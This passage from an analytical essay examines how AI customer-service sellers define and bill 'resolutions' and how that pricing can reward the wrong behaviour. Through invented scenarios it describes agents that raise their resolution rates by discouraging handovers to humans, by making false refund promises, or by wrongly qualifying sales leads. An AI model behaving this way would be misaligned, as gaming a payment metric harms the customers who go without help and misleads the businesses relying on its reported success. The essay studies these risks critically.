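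Fin charges for a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves. Sher acknowledges this and advises businesses to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a human, because Fin doesn't charge for those conversations. Fin also doesn't charge when a customer ignores a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

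Some charges have nothing to do with solving the problem. Fin charges $0.99 when it follows a procedure that the business set up to end with a human, such as collecting the details of a refund request. That charge is reasonable because the business asked for the work. Another charge is harder to justify. When a customer asks for a human, Fin may first ask for some information. Sher says that if the customer then gives up, Fin counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. But according to the same help page, Fin doesn't charge if a customer asks for a human at any point.

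A buyer could easily miss these details. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, states in its case study *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the answer resolved the issue. Fin's own billing rules contradict this and are the better source on what a business will pay.

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, uses a language model to check conversations in which the customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours. If the model judges that the agent dealt with the request, Zendesk calls the conversation a verified resolution and charges for it. Otherwise, the conversation is a contained resolution, which is free. Atlassian also uses a language model as a judge, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*. By contrast, Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* defines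 a resolution as any conversation that the AI handles without passing it to a human.

HubSpot, another maker of business software, charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. Under the rules in its *Understand the customer agent*, the agent must have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset. The conversation then counts as resolved unless the visitor asks for a human or triggers a handover rule within 72 hours of their last message. If an employee sees the agent struggling and takes over, that alone doesn't cancel the charge. After the 72 hours, neither a complaint nor a request for a human changes the status.

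Salesforce's terms are the hardest to pin down. In July 2026 it began selling Help Agent, a ready-made service agent, at $2 per resolution. Salesforce promised in its launch announcement that if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy, there is no charge". The formal definition is narrower. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, got it from Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at the company. A conversation counts as resolved if it meets all of these conditions:

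1. It has at least two turns of messages between the user and the agent.
2. The user's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
3. Either the user never escalates to a human, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

A customer who leaves unhappy without saying so can meet all three. Raje confirmed that if the user gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a human, Salesforce charges once the session passes its time limit, which is two hours for messages and ten minutes for voice calls. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". The launch promise therefore holds only for customers who express their unhappiness.

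| Seller | Price | When silence counts as success | What prevents or cancels the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | After 24 hours, in other companies' helpdesk software | The customer asks for more help, even much later, in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | Varies | After 72 hours, if Zendesk's language model agrees | The model judges the request unresolved, or a human takes over |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | After 72 hours | The visitor asks for a human within that time |
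| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | After two hours for messages, ten minutes for voice | Explicit negative feedback, or a request for a human |

These differences make the prices hard to compare. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*, an opinion piece, argues that every seller has its own definition of an outcome and that sellers "still control the definition of that subjective word, outcome". Fin and Help Agent have both belonged to Salesforce since it completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce, 2026), but they still charge different prices under different rules.

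### A bill for 1,000 conversations

An invented example shows how much the definition of an outcome matters. Suppose a business pays $0.99 for each conversation that ends without a request for more help. Out of 1,000 customers, 400 ask for a human and 600 leave without asking for more help. The agent has solved the problem for 480 of those 600, and the other 120 have given up. The business pays 600 × $0.99 = $594, of which $118.80 is for the customers who gave up.

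Now suppose 40 of the 120 return to the same conversation and an employee helps them. The seller cancels those charges, which leaves $79.20 in charges for failures. Then suppose the agent gets better at discouraging people from asking for a human, perhaps by offering one more suggestion each time, and 50 customers who would have asked give up instead. The bill rises by $49.50, although the agent has solved no more problems.

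| | Billed conversations | Bill | Part of the bill for failures | Reported resolution rate | Problems the agent solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quiet ending | 600 | $594.00 | $118.80 | 60% | 48% |
| 40 customers return | 560 | $554.40 | $79.20 | 56% | 48% |
| 50 more give up | 610 | $603.90 | $128.70 | 61% | 48% |

The last version is the worst for customers but has the highest reported resolution rate.

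Even so, payment is sensitive to correctness in this example. If we treat an unpaid conversation as a negative reaction, the business reacts negatively to 440 of the 520 unsolved problems in the second version and to none of the solved ones. The correctness gap is therefore 440/520, or about 0.85, compared with 0.20 for the invented chat product whose users complained about 30% of wrong answers. Customers who still need help often have to ask for it, and when they do, the seller isn't paid.

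One in seven of the billed conversations is a failure in which the customer didn't ask for a human, and the seller earns $0.99 from each. If it improved the agent so that those 80 customers got a correct answer, its income from them wouldn't change. The seller does earn more when the agent solves a problem for a customer who would otherwise have asked for a human.

A verifier like Zendesk's reduces this problem. Suppose it catches 60% of the 120 quiet failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the 480 solved problems. The seller would charge for 48 failures and 456 successes, so failures would make up about 10% of billed conversations instead of 20%. These error rates are invented, and Zendesk's descriptions of its verifier don't include real ones. Zendesk has a reason to be lenient, because a stricter verifier would reduce its revenue, although it could have skipped verification and charged for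 every quiet conversation.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The example assumed that customers never ask for a human after a correct answer, but they might if they don't like the answer.

Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds that the firm's rules don't allow. If the agent correctly refuses, 60 demand a human and 40 accept the answer. The seller earns $0.99 for each of the 40, or $39.60. If the agent wrongly promises every customer a refund within ten days, all 100 thank it and leave. When the money doesn't arrive, 25 return to the same conversation and the other 75 phone the firm or dispute the payment with their bank. The seller earns $0.99 for each of those 75, or $74.25.

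In this case, the business withholds payment for 25% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, so the correctness gap is 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35. Under HubSpot's rules, the seller would keep the money for all 100 false promises, because the 72 hours would run out a week before the refund was due.

A language model that only reads the conversation might not help, since the conversation would show a clear answer and a grateful customer. As Wang and colleagues argue about checkers, a verifier that has only the agent's information adds little. The model would need the firm's refund policy, or a record of whether the bank transfer went out.

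Prices can also influence the agent's own judgments. Fin's sales version decides whether a prospective buyer meets the business's criteria. Sher lists a price of $9.99 when Fin qualifies the prospect and $0.99 when it disqualifies them. For every hundred prospects, wrongly qualifying ten would bring in an extra $90. Salespeople would probably notice because they would have to talk to those ten people, so the mistake would be easier to catch than a false promise about a refund. HubSpot avoids the problem in its customer agent by counting a resolution whether the agent marks a lead as qualified, partially qualified or not qualified.

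### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a standard example, teachers paid for their pupils' test scores spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which it doesn't measure.

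In a simple version of the model, the worker divides their effort between two tasks and receives

pay = fixed wage + a × (measured result of task 1) + b × (measured result of task 2)

If the tasks compete for the same effort, the worker concentrates on whichever pays better, so both get attention only if the rewards are balanced. When the employer can't measure task 2, it can't pay a bonus for it, and any bonus for task 1 draws effort away from task 2. If task 2 matters enough, and the worker would do a reasonable job without a bonus, the best contract may be a fixed wage.

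A contract that pays $0.99 for each conversation a customer-service agent ends without a human doesn't reward correct answers to people who would leave quietly either way. Suppose one of the seller's engineers has a week to spare. She could improve the agent's answers so that it solves 20 more problems a month. Twelve of those customers would otherwise have asked for a human, so they bring in $11.88. The other eight would have left quietly, so they bring in nothing extra. Or she could make the agent offer one more suggestion before it transfers anyone, which would stop 15 people from reaching a human and bring in $14.85 without solving any problems. The second project earns slightly more, although only the first helps customers.

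This can happen without the seller intending any harm. A seller that tests several versions of its agent and keeps the one with the highest resolution rate may choose a more obstructive version without knowing why it scored best. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Stripe that outcome-based pricing has the whole company focused on raising resolution rates. That helps customers only to the extent that the rate measures solved problems.

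Older ways of charging have their own problems, so Holmström and Milgrom's argument doesn't mean that sellers should return to them. With a fixed fee per employee, the seller has no direct reason to discourage handovers, but also earns nothing directly from better answers. With a charge for every conversation, the seller gets paid even for obvious failures. HubSpot switched in April 2026 from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved one. At the old price, the 1,000 invented conversations would have cost the business $1,000, including $520 for unsolved problems. At the new price, they would cost $300 if all 600 quiet endings counted as resolved, including $60 for unsolved problems.

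The theory suggests that paying for outcomes will work best where the measured outcome captures most of what matters. If the agent resets a password and the customer says nothing more, they have probably logged in. But silence is very weak evidence that the agent correctly explained how a late payment affects a loan. Many such answers are hard for the customer to judge even after acting on them, so a longer waiting period wouldn't help much.

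### Whose result was it?

Even a real success may not be the agent's doing. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, gets a useless answer, and finds the parcel on the doorstep an hour later. The customer doesn't write back, and the seller charges for the conversation. A seller can also go unpaid when its agent does most of the work before an employee finishes it. Zendesk doesn't charge for that, and Raje says Salesforce doesn't either when the user leaves no feedback, even if its agent performed "many valuable activities".

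The problem grows with the size of the outcome. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026), Salesforce also negotiates contracts in which the price depends on how much its AI increases sales or reduces costs, which businesses care about far more than quiet conversations. But Stripe warns sellers that a rise in sales "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality", and that customers may argue over who deserves the credit unless the contract sets explicit rules.

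If the owner of the small firm buys an agent in the same month that she rewrites her confusing invoices, questions about them may fall by a third. To find out how much the agent contributed, she could send a random tenth of the questions to her staff and compare the costs. She could also see whether the agent was solving problems. However, a small firm may not have enough questions for a useful comparison, and the seller would lose a tenth of its business with her during the test.

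In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had in recent months given some major customers the option to pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling customer support. The report relies on one unnamed source, and the public summary doesn't explain how OpenAI and those customers decide that a task is complete. An AI developer that sells this way might also use the same results to train its models, so a bad definition of completion could affect both its revenue and its training.

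For coding agents, the obvious equivalent would be a fee for each merged pull request. But a merge is weak evidence of correct work unless a human has reviewed the change closely. Humans also sometimes make part of the change themselves, so the buyer and seller could disagree about whether the agent had earned the fee.

Buyers would be safer if they paid only for work that passed tests they had written and hidden from the agent. But writing good tests takes skill and time. A firm without a programmer would have to pay someone else to do it, and might then prefer an ordinary subscription.

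### What sellers risk and buyers can check

Outcome-based pricing does move some risk to the seller, who pays for computing whether or not the agent succeeds. Suppose each of the 1,000 conversations costs $0.20 to run. In the version of the example where 40 customers return, the seller spends $88 on the 440 conversations it can't charge for. Solving ten more of those problems would bring in $9.90 at almost no extra cost. This gives the seller a much stronger reason to fix visible failures than it had under a subscription. Peter Chittum, the editor-in-chief of the trade site Salesforce Ben, points out that this pricing works financially only if computing is cheap enough and the agent succeeds often.

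Buyers can also examine what they paid for. Dave Lynch, Intercom's vice-president of engineering, told Stripe that businesses can see and review what Fin resolved. Zendesk (2026) added a table showing which support tickets it counted as automated resolutions. Salesforce told Martin that it can provide transcripts in a dispute, though only to check that it applied its rules correctly. If a business disputed a charge for a customer who left without saying anything, the rules would presumably allow the charge.

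Reading transcripts can reveal mistakes that the end customer missed. The owner of the small firm knows her own payment terms, so she would recognise the wrong due date that her customer accepted. But she can't tell from the text whether a customer managed to follow sensible instructions, so she would have to contact the customer to find out.

If reading a conversation takes three minutes and the reader earns $25 an hour, checking all 560 billed conversations would cost $700, more than the $554.40 bill. Checking a random sample of 100 would estimate the share of failures to within about seven percentage points, but it would cost $125, more than the $79.20 the business pays for failures. So auditing just to recover the charges makes little sense, and a business will do it only if it worries about losing the customers.

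Buyers sometimes notice false resolutions without a formal audit. In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer wrote in May 2024 that their old chatbot, which they hadn't changed, was suddenly recording about 1,300 resolutions a month, many of them false. Their plan included 210, and they expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. They wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only when the end user confirmed it. This is one customer's account, but it shows that charging for a result can make a business look closely at a number it had ignored.

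Zendesk has since tightened some of its rules. The earlier rules, in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, counted certain automatic email replies as resolutions if nobody answered within 72 hours, with no mention of checking whether the reply had helped. Zendesk stopped charging for these replies in May 2026. It is unclear how much the complaints contributed to the decision.

The same update made another figure less informative. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate on a business's dashboard now includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If the verifier correctly judged every conversation in the first version of the example, the rate would rise from 48% to 60% without any change in the agent. Zendesk warned customers that the rate might rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions.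 But a manager who sees the higher rate when deciding whether to renew could easily conclude that the agent had improved.

Renewals are the buyer's strongest protection, because a seller that annoys the buyer's customers may lose the whole contract. How well this works depends on whether the buyer hears about the failures. A customer who leaves for a competitor may never explain why, and the buyer may blame its prices or the economy. If the buyer does find out, it can also negotiate better terms. Mansfield, whose employer sells advice on software contracts, recommends that the order itself include examples of what does and doesn't count as a resolution, along with rules for disputes and for checking the bill.

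A business could ask for terms that address the problems above. It could refuse to pay when a customer stops replying after certain kinds of question, such as those about refunds. It could extend the period in which a complaint cancels the charge, and count complaints that arrive by phone or in a new chat. The seller would probably ask for a higher price because it would be taking on more risk, including from customers who complain about correct answers.

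### Has this pricing made agents more accurate?

The sellers' published figures don't show whether paying only for outcomes rewards correct work. Salesforce reports that its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site and resolved 70% of them, but no outside business was paying for those resolutions, and Salesforce itself decided what counted as one. HubSpot said that its agent already resolved 65% of conversations when it announced the new price, so that figure can't show the price's effect. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* cites the analyst firm's own survey of 830 people who make software decisions, in which 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing. That figure measures how common the contracts are and doesn't cover the quality of the work.

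HubSpot's pricing change could be a natural test, since the same product moved from one kind of contract to the other on a known date. Researchers could compare how many end customers contacted the business again about the same problem before and after the switch. But the agent was probably improving anyway, and the new pricing may also have changed which questions businesses gave it.

A business that pays for every conversation might send the agent only 500 easy questions a month, of which the agent solves 80%. Once failures are mostly free, the business might add 500 hard questions, of which the agent solves 30%. The resolution rate would fall from 80% to 55%, but the number of solved problems would rise from 400 to 550.

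A better test would randomly assign businesses that use the same agent to pay either per conversation or per resolution, and give both groups the same mix of questions. A week later, researchers would ask a sample of customers whether their problem was solved, and have the businesses check the agent's answers against their own policies. If the theory is right, the agent would pass fewer customers to humans when businesses pay per resolution, but customers who left without asking for more help would be no more likely to have received a correct answer than those in the other group.
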